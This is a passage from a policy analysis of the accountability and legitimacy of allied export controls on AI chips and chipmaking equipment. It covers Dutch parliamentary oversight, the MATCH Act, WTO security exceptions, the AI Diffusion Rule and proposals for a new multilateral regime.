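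Two years later, members asked about the US Congress's demand for details of ASML's sales to China. The minister would not discuss what the government had said to its partners, again citing confidentiality (Tweede Kamer). The House select committee on China, which had made the demand, published some of its findings in October 2025. It reported that ASML and four other toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024. Dutch voters could therefore learn more about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment from an American report than from a Dutch one.

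Confidential briefings allow some oversight. A member who learns that the government has licensed a worrying sale can press the minister in private, or vote against her without giving the full reason. But the member can't show voters the evidence, so they can't judge whether the member did a good job. Suzanne Kröger, a Green Left-Labour member, complained during the 2025–26 session that even the routine monthly reports had not been updated for months (Tweede Kamer).

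Dutch courts offer a way to challenge export decisions that American courts don't. Human rights groups sued the Dutch government over its exports of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, and in February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered it to stop them. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the lower court should have left the decision to the minister, but it told the government to reassess the licence within six weeks. The groups could sue because they knew about the exports and because the rules on weapons include human rights criteria. To challenge an unpublished licence for a DUV machine, they would first have to find out that it existed.

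#### The debate of November 2026

The Dutch parliament's most forceful recent action on chip controls was directed at a US bill, the MATCH Act. In the budget debate on 26 November 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Michiel Hoogeveen of the right-wing party JA21 proposed a motion against the bill, and members of eight other parties signed it, including the Socialists. Geert Wilders's PVV was the only party at the debate that did not sign (Nieuws.nl).

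The house then took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026)).

The motion also said that the Netherlands already has a very strict export policy. Confidential briefings may have given some members good grounds for this claim, but anyone relying on the published figures could not check it, because they leave out most of the exports in dispute. The near-unanimous support strengthened Sjoerdsma's position in Washington but put no pressure on him to explain which machines his ministry still allows to be exported.

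### Japan and the European Parliament

Japan consulted the public before it acted. Its law on administrative procedure normally requires ministries to allow at least 30 days for comments on a draft order. The trade ministry published its draft list of 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, took comments until late April and issued the final rules in May, two months before they took effect. Foreigners could comment, and the China Semiconductor Industry Association publicly opposed the plan while the period was open. The final list still had 23 types. Comments can improve the definitions in a rule, but they seldom reverse a decision that a government has already promised to its allies.

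The Japanese parliament did not have to vote on the list, because the ministry could add items under the existing law. Exporters sued over the use of that law in 1969, after the government followed CoCom's rules and refused them licences for goods they wanted to show at a trade fair in Beijing and Shanghai. The Tokyo District Court awarded no damages but found the refusals unlawful, because the law then allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons. Parliament later added international peace and security as a ground. The case shows that a private understanding among governments does not by itself determine what officials may do to a company at home.

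The European Parliament can block changes to the EU's common control list, but it can't rewrite them. The Commission amends the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object, usually within two months. An objection by the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of the 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Parliament has no vote on a national list such as the Dutch one and no part in licensing. It does receive reports, including one the Commission sent in June 2026 on how the dual-use regulation was working (European Commission's *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026)).

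### Nobody answers for the group

Each government answers to someone at home, however imperfectly, but their 2023 understanding is harder to hold to account. It has no published text, so outsiders have no agreed standard by which to judge it. It also has no secretariat to collect licensing figures, no joint evaluation of whether the controls work, and no joint body to hear complaints from companies that think the governments have treated them unfairly.

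Grant and Keohane list seven ways in which the powerful can face consequences in world politics. Very few of them reach this group.

| Type of accountability | How it usually works | In the 2023 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline subordinates | Ministers control their own officials, but nobody stands above the group |
| Supervisory | Governments oversee an organization they created | They created no organization |
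| Fiscal | Funders withhold money | The group has no budget of its own |
| Legal | Courts enforce rules | National courts can review some national decisions, but not the understanding |
| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Companies can move production or investment, but this punishes a country, not the group |
| Peer | Counterparts judge one another's work | Officials consult, but in private |
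| Public reputation | Criticism damages a government's standing | Possible, but critics lack information |

Peer accountability could work best here, because the partners know the technology and have reason to watch one another. CoCom members examined each other's requests for exceptions, and the United States and Japan later reviewed each other's supercomputer licences. The chip partners have not disclosed any similar reviews. Outsiders can see only pressure from the strongest member, the United States. American penalties harm a partner, but in Grant and Keohane's account, a sanction is part of accountability only if whoever imposes it has a recognized right to enforce a standard that both sides accept. The Dutch government rejects the American claim to that right.

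The lack of a common text also means that each government answers for its own part of a joint decision and none has to defend the whole. Suppose Dutch officials refuse a licence for a machine bound for a memory factory in Wuhan, partly because American officials asked them to. The Dutch government maintains that its licence requirement is its own decision (Tweede Kamer), and it won't disclose what its partners have said. American officials can point out that the Dutch made the licensing decision.

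### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Governments have three serious arguments for keeping these dealings private: China might retaliate, companies would lose trade secrets, and public consultation takes time. How much secrecy each one justifies depends on what officials want to withhold and for how long.

The Netherlands and Japan did not name China in 2023, which may have given Beijing less reason to punish them. But the rules have to be public so that companies can obey them, and China announced its controls on gallium and germanium within days of the first Dutch rules. Secrecy about the talks did not hide the outcome from Beijing, though it may still protect a partner that made a concession Beijing has not discovered.

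Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a customer's name, a price or the details of a new factory, but a weaker reason to withhold a national total for the previous year. The Dutch government has a harder problem than a country with dozens of exporters, because ASML is so dominant a supplier that even totals reveal information about its business. The government could have reduced that risk by delaying the figures or combining several kinds of machine, but it chose to omit the figures.

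The need for speed is the best argument for secrecy before a rule takes effect, because advance notice lets buyers stockpile. Japan's comment period was part of the gap that Chinese buyers used to stock up in 2023. Once a rule is in force, publishing its reasons and results gives buyers no extra time to stockpile. The argument also doesn't apply to the H200 decision, which loosened a control and gave Nvidia's Chinese customers a reason to wait rather than rush to buy.

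Officials also need to speak frankly to one another. A Japanese diplomat might admit in private that a proposed control would ruin a particular supplier, but would be less likely to do so if the Dutch minister had to repeat it in parliament. This is a reason to keep the record of a negotiation confidential, but not the resulting agreement, because legislators can't judge whether a concession was worth making if they don't know what their government conceded.

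### When Congress gains, allied parliaments can lose

The three bills in the American defence package would make the controls more accountable to Americans, which is a clear improvement under the delegation model. Legislators would vote on rules that BIS now writes without them, officials would have to report to Congress, and a president would find it harder to change policy after a private meeting with a chief executive.

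The AI Overwatch Act's effect on other countries depends on whose decisions it replaces, and it mainly limits what the US president can license. The Dutch and Japanese parliaments would lose almost no power, because their governments do not control exports of advanced AI chips.

The MATCH Act would give Congress control over some export decisions that allied governments now make. Suppose the Dutch cabinet wants to let ASML sell an older immersion machine to a Chinese factory that makes chips for cars, and a majority in parliament agrees. Under the present rules, the ministry can grant the licence, and voters who dislike the decision can vote against the parties behind it. If American law forbids the sale, the Dutch parliament cannot reverse that decision, and Dutch voters cannot vote out the members of Congress who made it.

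A statute also leaves allies less room to negotiate. When BIS makes the rules, a Dutch trade minister can bargain with the Commerce Secretary over a definition or an exemption, and must then defend the result at home. The more Congress limits the president by statute, the fewer concessions the Secretary can offer, so the minister has less to bring back and the Dutch parliament has less to judge.

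Allied parliaments had only a modest say to begin with. The Dutch controls are ministerial regulations that did not require a parliamentary vote, and members have seen little of how the ministry applies them. A supporter of the MATCH Act could fairly argue that an open vote in Congress is more democratic than a confidential understanding between ministers, but that is true only for American voters. For Dutch voters, the Act would shift decisions from their own government, which tells them too little, to a legislature that is not accountable to them.

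## Is it legitimate for a few governments to decide who may buy AI chips?

Legitimacy means having the right to decide for others, not just the power. A government can be fully accountable to its own voters and still have no right to decide for anyone else. A group of governments might have that right because the people it binds agreed to be bound, because it decides by a fair procedure, or because its rules bring good results that nobody could get otherwise.

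An export control can be legitimate on some of these grounds and not on others. The Dutch government consented to the ban on selling EUV machines to China, and the ban has held back Chinese chipmaking, but Chinese buyers never got a hearing.

### Whom do the controls bind?

ASML is a Dutch company, and hardly anyone doubts the Dutch government's right to control its exports or tax it. But a Malaysian data centre that needs American permission to rent its chips to Alibaba has to obey a government that Malaysians had no part in choosing. American law restricts Alibaba itself only indirectly, by forbidding other companies to serve it.

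Suppliers can gain power over a buyer by refusing to sell together when the buyer has nowhere else to go. One baker who turns a customer away doesn't normally govern him, but if the only three bakers in town agree to do so, they decide whether he eats bread. The countries that supply advanced chips and lithography machines have that kind of control, so a Chinese buyer has some claim to fair consideration, even if it has no right to a chip.

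### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Robert Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a test of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that a legitimate institution gives others a reason to respect its rules even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. It doesn't have to be fully just, since people disagree too much about justice for any institution to meet that standard.

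In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", Buchanan and Keohane reject two simple tests of legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because a government that violates its own citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. Global democracy is not feasible, because there is no worldwide public that debates common problems and no structure through which it could decide them. They propose a "Complex Standard" that combines several requirements. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment is barely an institution, but its members coordinate rules and punish companies that break them, so the standard is still a useful guide.

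| Requirement | What it means | How the chip controls do |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect rights keep agreeing, though a few may refuse | The Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023, but the Netherlands rejects the MATCH Act |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | Well, since nobody needs an advanced chip for safety, freedom or subsistence |
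| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do significantly better | Well for EUV machines, less clearly for other items |
| Integrity | Conduct matches the declared goals and procedures | Doubtful since the United States began taking a share of H200 sales |
| Openness to challenge | Outsiders get reasons and information, and can contest the goals themselves | Badly, since the members have published no common text or evaluation |

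Buchanan and Keohane treat the three middle requirements as matters of degree, so an institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad. They are stricter about openness. Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution works, but they can see when it withholds the information they would need to judge. If the institution persists, they may presume that it is illegitimate.

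On this standard, the controls do not need the Chinese government's consent, but the interests of Chinese people still count. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Suppose a hospital in Chengdu wants restricted chips to read medical scans. American officials have publicly justified refusing on the grounds that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" channels civilian technology to the army. But under a presumption of denial, the hospital can do almost nothing to show that it is an exception, which is unfair even if the reason for refusing is good.

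### China's complaint about secrecy

China says the controls are discriminatory. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" export control order, and its embassy in Washington told Chow in July 2026 that the United States should stop "weaponising" trade and technology.

Unequal treatment can be fair, because a supplier can have good reasons to treat a military rival differently from an ally. China accepts this in practice. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it decides who may buy its gallium and rare earths. This makes it hard to believe that Beijing objects to selective supply in principle, though its complaint could still be valid.

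China's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any right to buy chips. At a WTO meeting on 3–4 April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands whether they had made a deal and whether WTO members should be able to review it. *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export* (Feng, 2023) reports the replies. The United States said the meeting was not the place to discuss national security. Japan said it followed its own export law and WTO rules. The European Union said a Dutch ministerial decree was coming. In this account, none of them confirmed or denied the deal.

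WTO law gives some grounds for questioning whether the arrangement is legitimate. Article X:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, requires governments to publish agreements between them that affect trade policy. The three governments could answer that they have only an "understanding", the word some officials preferred in 2023. They could also cite an exception for confidential information whose release would harm the public interest. But if they say their agreement is too informal to publish, they can't easily tell outsiders to respect it as a common rule.

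### What does WTO law allow?

Article XI:1 of the GATT bans almost all limits on exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it specifically names export licences. It covers informal limits too. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its chipmakers from selling too cheaply abroad, and its trade ministry then pressed companies to comply without formally ordering them to. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that this pressure amounted to an export restriction. A modern licence requirement with a presumption of denial is a much clearer example of an export restriction, so the chip controls need an exception.

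Article XXI of the GATT provides an exception for security. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods traded "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". Members may also withhold information when disclosure would harm their essential security.

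Governments disagree about who decides whether the exception applies. The United States says each member decides for itself. USTR (2023), the US trade representative's office, restated in a letter about the chip case that national security is not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. WTO panels have read the article differently in four disputes:

- **Russia and Ukraine, 2019.** Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel held that it must decide for itself whether one of the three situations exists. The member then chooses its response, but it must act in good faith and the response must have a minimally plausible link to its security. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.
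- **Saudi Arabia and Qatar, 2020.** The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It found no plausible link between Saudi security and the country's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating a Qatari broadcaster.
- **American tariffs on steel and aluminium, December 2022.** The panels found no emergency grave enough to justify the tariffs.
- **American labelling of Hong Kong goods, December 2022.** The United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". It lost for the same reason.

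The United States would therefore take a risk if it defended the chip controls by claiming an emergency. Its relations with China are tense, but the two countries still trade on a huge scale, and it has approved sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies.

The exception for military supplies fits better. It would clearly cover a processor for a Chinese army laboratory, but it would cover one for Alibaba's shopping site only if a panel read "indirectly" very broadly. A lithography machine's link to military use is even less direct. The four disputes concerned emergencies, so they don't settle how broadly to read "indirectly".

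China filed its WTO complaint against the United States on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings. Kanth (2022), in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, reports that China accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions China invoked, including the ban on export restrictions and the duties to treat all members equally and to publish trade rules. The United States let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia, citing its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

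China could have asked for a panel in February 2023, 60 days after filing its complaint. As of January 2026, USTR still listed the case as pending and recorded no panel. The complaint predates the deal with the Netherlands and Japan, so it would not test that deal directly.

Even a clear win might bring China little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses can still file an appeal and leave the dispute unresolved, as the United States did with both 2022 disputes. This year Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 97th time on behalf of 130 members, and the United States again opposed it, according to World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India*.

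China may also have reasons not to pursue the case. It lost a WTO dispute over its rare earth exports in 2014, and its newer mineral controls would be harder to defend if a panel read Article XXI narrowly.

### What do developing countries object to?

Developing countries complained about supplier groups long before the chip controls. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons recognize a right to share in the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. SIPRI (2024) notes that none of these treaties obliges a country to hand over any technology, and that buyers have to meet conditions first. Many governments still feel that suppliers have upheld the treaties' prohibitions while neglecting the promise to share technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made that view more plausible when it exempted India from its rules in 2008.

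China has pursued this grievance through a series of UN resolutions. The December 2024 resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2024), expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It urges members not to keep restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, but does not mention chips.

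Support for the resolution in the UN General Assembly grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, when it was adopted with 53 votes against and 24 abstentions. Its sharpest paragraph, on undue restrictions, received less support in a separate committee vote that November, with 87 countries in favor and 53 opposed (UN General Assembly, 2024).

The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 3 December 2026. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who presented the vote as a rejection of export control "abuse" and a technological "iron curtain".

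The vote is weaker evidence than Guo suggests, because countries supported these resolutions for different reasons. SIPRI thinks many governments were objecting more to sanctions and national controls by the United States, the EU and other Western states than to the standing supplier groups. Some members of those groups also backed the resolutions. Brazil had just chaired both the nuclear and the missile group when it voted in favour, and South Africa, a member of the nuclear group, has supported every resolution up to 2024. It is therefore too simple to dismiss the 2024 text as a vehicle for China's own quarrel, as Western governments did.

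Those votes also matter under the standard of Buchanan and Keohane, who would give little weight to a dictatorship's consent, because Brazil, Colombia and South Africa are democracies. If democratic consent is a presumptive requirement, the suppliers' consent alone seems a weak basis for any control that reaches beyond their own companies.

Western states replied at the UN that export controls build the trust that makes sensitive trade possible. They cited studies in which countries with export controls take a larger part in high-technology trade. That correlation proves little, because rich countries tend to have both more high-technology trade and more regulators. SIPRI defends the suppliers better by pointing out that export controls are only one of many obstacles to technology transfer.

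The 2022 chip controls did not target most developing countries, which could buy AI chips freely if they could afford them. In January 2025 the United States gave many of these countries, and some of its allies, a more direct reason to object.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions that Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The exceptions sorted countries into what soon became known as three tiers:

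- **Tier 1** consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could buy practically without limit.
- **Tier 2** contained most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and Switzerland. Each country had a general limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, which is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s.
- **Tier 3** contained China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. They could buy almost nothing.

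The tier 2 limit was somewhat flexible. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it, data centre companies could qualify for separate allowances, and a government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington. But the basic limit did not depend on a country's population. It would have allowed India one H100 for roughly every 29,000 people and Luxembourg one for about every 13.

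Officials had a security argument for covering friendly countries, since smugglers had been moving chips through third countries. They also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world’s AI runs on American rails". A Polish minister might accept tighter smuggling checks for the sake of common security, but she would have much less reason to accept a national limit meant partly to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States.

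The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members out of the top tier, even though they share a single market with the other ten. The European Commission said the same day that it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations". Poland's digital affairs minister also objected, and Nvidia called the rule "misguided".

The rule's procedure was as open to criticism as its content. BIS put the rule into effect on 13 January 2025 and invited comments afterwards, receiving 67. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, so foreign governments had four months to argue for a different tier, but they had no formal right to a hearing.

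On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Outsiders' objections evidently had some influence. But Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule and the new administration wanted to sell more chips, so it is hard to say how much the complaints of countries such as Poland would have achieved on their own.

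The licence requirements of November 2026 also cover Brazil, and BIS again made them effective before the comment period ended.

### The case for deciding without the target

No state has a general duty to sell a rival the means to fight it. Almost every government accepts this for weapons, and American officials extend it to chips that could help design them. But the controls also block a lot of civilian use, which makes them harder to justify. Defenders can reply that chips are easy to move, so a promise to keep them in a hospital gives little assurance. That is a good argument for refusing exports that nobody can monitor, but it is hard to reconcile with licensing H200s to Chinese companies in return for a share of the revenue.

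Defenders also say that most trade stays open. ASML earned about €9.52 billion from Chinese customers in 2025, or 29% of its sales, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. This is far from a general embargo, but the value of the remaining trade is a poor guide to the harm, because a factory that lacks one irreplaceable machine may be unable to make an advanced chip even if it can buy everything else.

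Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement suggest that a body that included China could not have adopted the controls. Even a mild proposal can divide the UN. In November 2026 a committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, though in that case the objections came from American and European governments (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

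This argument justifies leaving China out of a decision about China, but not leaving out everyone else. Brazil and Malaysia are not the target, so consulting them would not give the target a veto. Buchanan and Keohane also point out that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states acting within an institution than from powerful states that no institution constrains. An unpublished deal among three governments offers outsiders very little of that protection.

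The defence of the controls with the widest appeal is that they also benefit countries outside the group. If powerful AI makes cyberattacks or weapons easier to develop, a country such as Kenya may be safer when fewer governments have it and defenders have more time to prepare. But Kenya also loses if the controls slow Chinese companies that release cheap models for anyone to download, and it has to trust the countries that keep the most powerful systems. Supplier governments can't assume that outsiders would think the possible gain in safety outweighs these drawbacks.

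### Does consent under threat count?

Buchanan and Keohane hold that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. Their example is a weak democracy that joins the WTO because staying out would hurt it too much. Its formal agreement is weak evidence that it thinks the rules are fair.

Treaty law is less strict. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention condemned such pressure in a separate declaration instead. An agreement can therefore be legally valid and still have a weak claim to legitimacy.

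One way to distinguish pressure from ordinary bargaining is to ask whether a partner would be left worse off than it was entitled to be before. By this test, a penalty for staying out is pressure, while a payment for joining is ordinary bargaining. The United States could argue that it would not be penalizing anyone by ending the supply of American light sources for ASML machines bound for China, because it may refuse that sale just as it may refuse to sell to China.

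That answer is fairly convincing for a part made in San Diego, but much less so for the April text of the MATCH Act, which would cover foreign-made machines containing any controlled American content. A government that claims authority over a whole machine because of one small part is deciding about more than its own goods.

European leaders have made a similar distinction. Chen reports that Prime Minister Jetten called the bill "extra-jurisdictional" in Paris on 2 December. Two days earlier, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had said that the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also claimed that European controls had "no leakage", which no one outside the governments can verify.

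A democracy's refusal would not automatically make the controls illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane accept that democracies may resist a rule for bad reasons, and an American official could say that the Netherlands is protecting ASML's profits at its allies' expense. The case for the MATCH Act would then have to rest on its results and procedure. If the Netherlands matched American controls to escape the penalty, its compliance would not be evidence that it agreed with them.

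Malaysia is closer to the weak state in Buchanan and Keohane's example. Its government had little real choice when it told data centres to comply with American chip rules, because the industry would be worth much less without American chips.

The 2023 understanding is harder to judge because its terms are secret, so the public can't tell how freely the Netherlands and Japan agreed to them. Dutch ministers have consistently called their controls a national decision, and they extended them in 2024 and 2025, which suggests they agreed willingly. But the United States could have extended its own rules to ASML throughout that time, and nobody outside the governments knows whether American officials threatened to do so during the talks.

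## What rules would make such a group work better and answer for what it does?

Several authors have proposed a more formal group than the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) wanted allied democracies to create a successor to CoCom, building on their cooperation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023, CSIS called for a coalition on advanced chips with a wider membership than the Wassenaar Arrangement. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries buy AI chips if they adopted AI safety rules. The newest proposal, Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, calls for a "CoCom 2.0" that would start with chipmaking equipment.

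| | Wolf and Weinstein | CSIS | Just Security | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A core group of "techno-democracies", not yet named | Also countries outside Wassenaar, such as Singapore, Israel and Taiwan | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | The few countries that supply advanced chips, then any that meet the conditions |
| Scope | Security, economic and human rights problems that the existing regimes can't handle | Advanced chips, with a clear list of technologies | Chipmaking equipment, later the whole chip supply chain | The most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
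| Decision rule | Members decide together, with no voting rule given | None given | None given | An international AI agency helps check who complies |
| Enforcement | National law, with minimum powers and staff for each member | Coordinated customs and end-user checks | Trade benefits for joining, the MATCH Act for refusing | No large chip purchases for countries that fail the checks |
| Openness | Leaves open how to share data with academics and industry | Advance notice of exports to other members | None given | A known way for excluded countries to gain access |

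The three proposals for supplier groups don't explain how members would vote. Just Security calls Wassenaar's consensus process too burdensome but offers no replacement. If every member had to agree, Germany could block a control on etching machines even if the control mostly affected American and Japanese companies. The group could instead require agreement only from governments with a major supplier of the item. A control on EUV machines would then need only Dutch consent, and one on immersion DUV machines would need Dutch and Japanese consent.

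Other proposals differ on how much a group should do. Reinsch and Denamiel's *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* proposes a regime that would also coordinate rules of use and investment. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export control regime proposed for critical technologies*, that regime would handle export controls through a small group for each technology, made up of countries active in that sector. Benson and Mouradian's *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* would add investment screening and joint industrial strategy. Each added area would give members more to offer one another, but also more to disagree about.

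### Keeping members from undercutting one another

A published common list would give outsiders a standard for judging the group. It could also close gaps between national lists, such as the one that lets Tokyo Electron sell China etching tools that Lam Research can't. South Korea could use the list directly as a legal basis for controls, because its trade ministry is now allowed to control items that a group of countries has agreed on.

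The main drawback is diplomatic. European allies fear that Beijing would see controls openly aimed at China as a provocation, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The group could list items without naming a destination, as the Netherlands and Japan already do, but then the list would not show which sales its members had promised to refuse.

Members could also tell one another when they refuse a licence, as the nuclear and chemical groups do. Dutch officials already record refusals in an EU database, and any other EU country that receives a similar application must consult them, according to the government's report to parliament, *Dutch export control policy on strategic goods in 2023* (2025). The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are outside that system.

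These notices contain commercial information. If the Dutch government refuses to let ASML supply a factory in Wuhan, Japanese officials learn from the notice that the factory wants a machine that Nikon might also sell. Members would have to keep the notices away from officials who promote exports. They would also need to share some of the intelligence behind a refusal, and Wolf suggests exchanging declassified versions.

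A ban on backfilling would go further than a duty to consult, which still lets a country approve the sale. But the ban would be hard to apply. Suppose a Japanese company sold China 100 machines a year before the United States restricted its American rival, and sells 140 afterwards. If the market grew by 20%, the company would have sold about 120 anyway, so about 20 of its sales are backfilling. Officials couldn't tell which 20 sales to block. They could cap the company at its old market share, but that would stop it from competing for a larger one, much as a cartel does.

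Compensation would make such a ban easier to accept. As in the game between two suppliers, compensation would cost less if members agreed on it before any of them acted, but long talks would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips.

The group should compensate companies for lost profit rather than lost sales. By the highest estimate, ASML could lose $9 billion in sales under the MATCH Act. Assuming a 30% profit margin, its lost profit would be $2.7 billion. The loss would be smaller if ASML could sell the same machines to other customers, but ASML would know much more about whether it could than the officials paying it.

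Other benefits would not require a fund. Wolf and Weinstein propose reducing licensing rules for trade among members and exempting them from most American controls on foreign-made goods. Just Security cites the US trade agreement with Taiwan, which offers better trading terms in return for matching export controls. A CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) recommends new incentives for allies and fewer unilateral American controls on equipment.

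### Reviewing controls and lifting them

An expiry date would make members reconsider a control before it became useless, which is what happened to the supercomputer thresholds. But its effect depends on the voting rule. If ending a control takes unanimous agreement, any one member can keep it in force. Requiring unanimous renewal instead would let any one member end it, and China would know exactly when to put pressure on the most exposed government. Renewal by majority would reduce that risk, but an outvoted government would be bound by a control it wanted to end.

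Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act's chip ban would last at least 18 months. This minimum would prevent early loosening but would not guarantee a later review.

Thresholds may need revision more often than the controls themselves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel regularly revise limits on the computing power used for AI training. They note that the European Commission can already update such a threshold without full parliamentary approval. The same method would suit chip controls, but it would give legislators less say over a technical change that could open or close a large market.

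A yearly independent evaluation would help members decide whether to renew. Evaluators would need confidential shipment data, and they should choose in advance what to measure, such as China's output of high-bandwidth memory, so that a government couldn't pick whichever figure favoured its policy. To allow for stockpiling, the group could publish data every year but judge a control's effect over three years. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, since details of how chips get through would help smugglers.

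China has no stated way to get the controls lifted. The April text of the MATCH Act comes close to setting a condition: a machine stops being a "chokepoint" once a country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. That would reward China for replacing foreign machines, the outcome suppliers least want. A condition about China's conduct would give Beijing a better reason to cooperate, but the members would first have to agree on what they want. If they want to stay ahead in AI permanently, no promise from China would be enough.

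### Reporting on a single exporter

Statistical offices usually protect a company's secrets by adding its figures to those of its competitors. This wouldn't work for immersion DUV machines, because only ASML and Nikon make them. If the Netherlands and Japan published a joint total, Nikon could subtract its own sales to find ASML's. The Dutch ministry, which now leaves these machines out of its published figures, would have to protect ASML in some other way.

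One method is to publish ranges a year late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ministry receives 60 applications for one machine each and approves 50, and that ASML ships all 50 to China that year.

| | What the ministry knows | What it publishes a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines shipped | 50 | 40–60 |
| Value | €3.5 billion | €3–4 billion |
| Share of applications refused | 17% | 10–20% |
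| Machines for research institutes | 2 | Fewer than 5 |

Anyone could work out an average price of €70 million from the exact figures. The published ranges only place the average between €50 million (€3 billion ÷ 60) and €100 million (€4 billion ÷ 40), which is too vague to help Nikon bid against ASML. The ranges also don't identify any customer.

Parliament would learn whether the ministry refuses many or few applications and whether research institutes are getting the machines. Members could check their own motion's claim that Dutch policy is very strict. They could see the exact figures and individual licences in confidence, and the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, could confirm for voters that the published ranges match the files.

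The report for 2023 shows how grouping can hide too much. The Netherlands issued dual-use licences worth almost €21 billion that year, but "global" licences, which let a company make many shipments to many countries, made up 98% of that value. The government couldn't assign their value to destinations, so its map covers only individual licences, worth €295 million. A rule for DUV machines should therefore require counts of shipments as well as licences.

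The same report gives the total number of refusals (14 in 2023) but no details, because details could reveal what Dutch intelligence knows about attempts to buy sensitive goods. Publishing a range for the number of refused DUV applications would reveal little more than that total.

A year's delay would not be unusual, since the lower house did not debate the report for 2022 until 29 February 2024. But a year would be too long to stop a bad sale, because the machine would already be in the factory. In urgent cases, the ministry could notify members confidentially within two weeks, as it already does publicly for large weapons sales.

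The method can't protect all of ASML's secrets. ASML publishes its total sales to China, which were about €9.5 billion in 2025, so publishing licensed sales of €3–4 billion would let readers calculate that immersion machines made up roughly 32–42% of its business there. Any report that gave parliament the size of these exports would disclose that share. The loss seems acceptable, because the Chinese government can already learn from its own customs officers what arrives, and so can know more about these exports than Dutch voters do.

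### Could buyers earn access?

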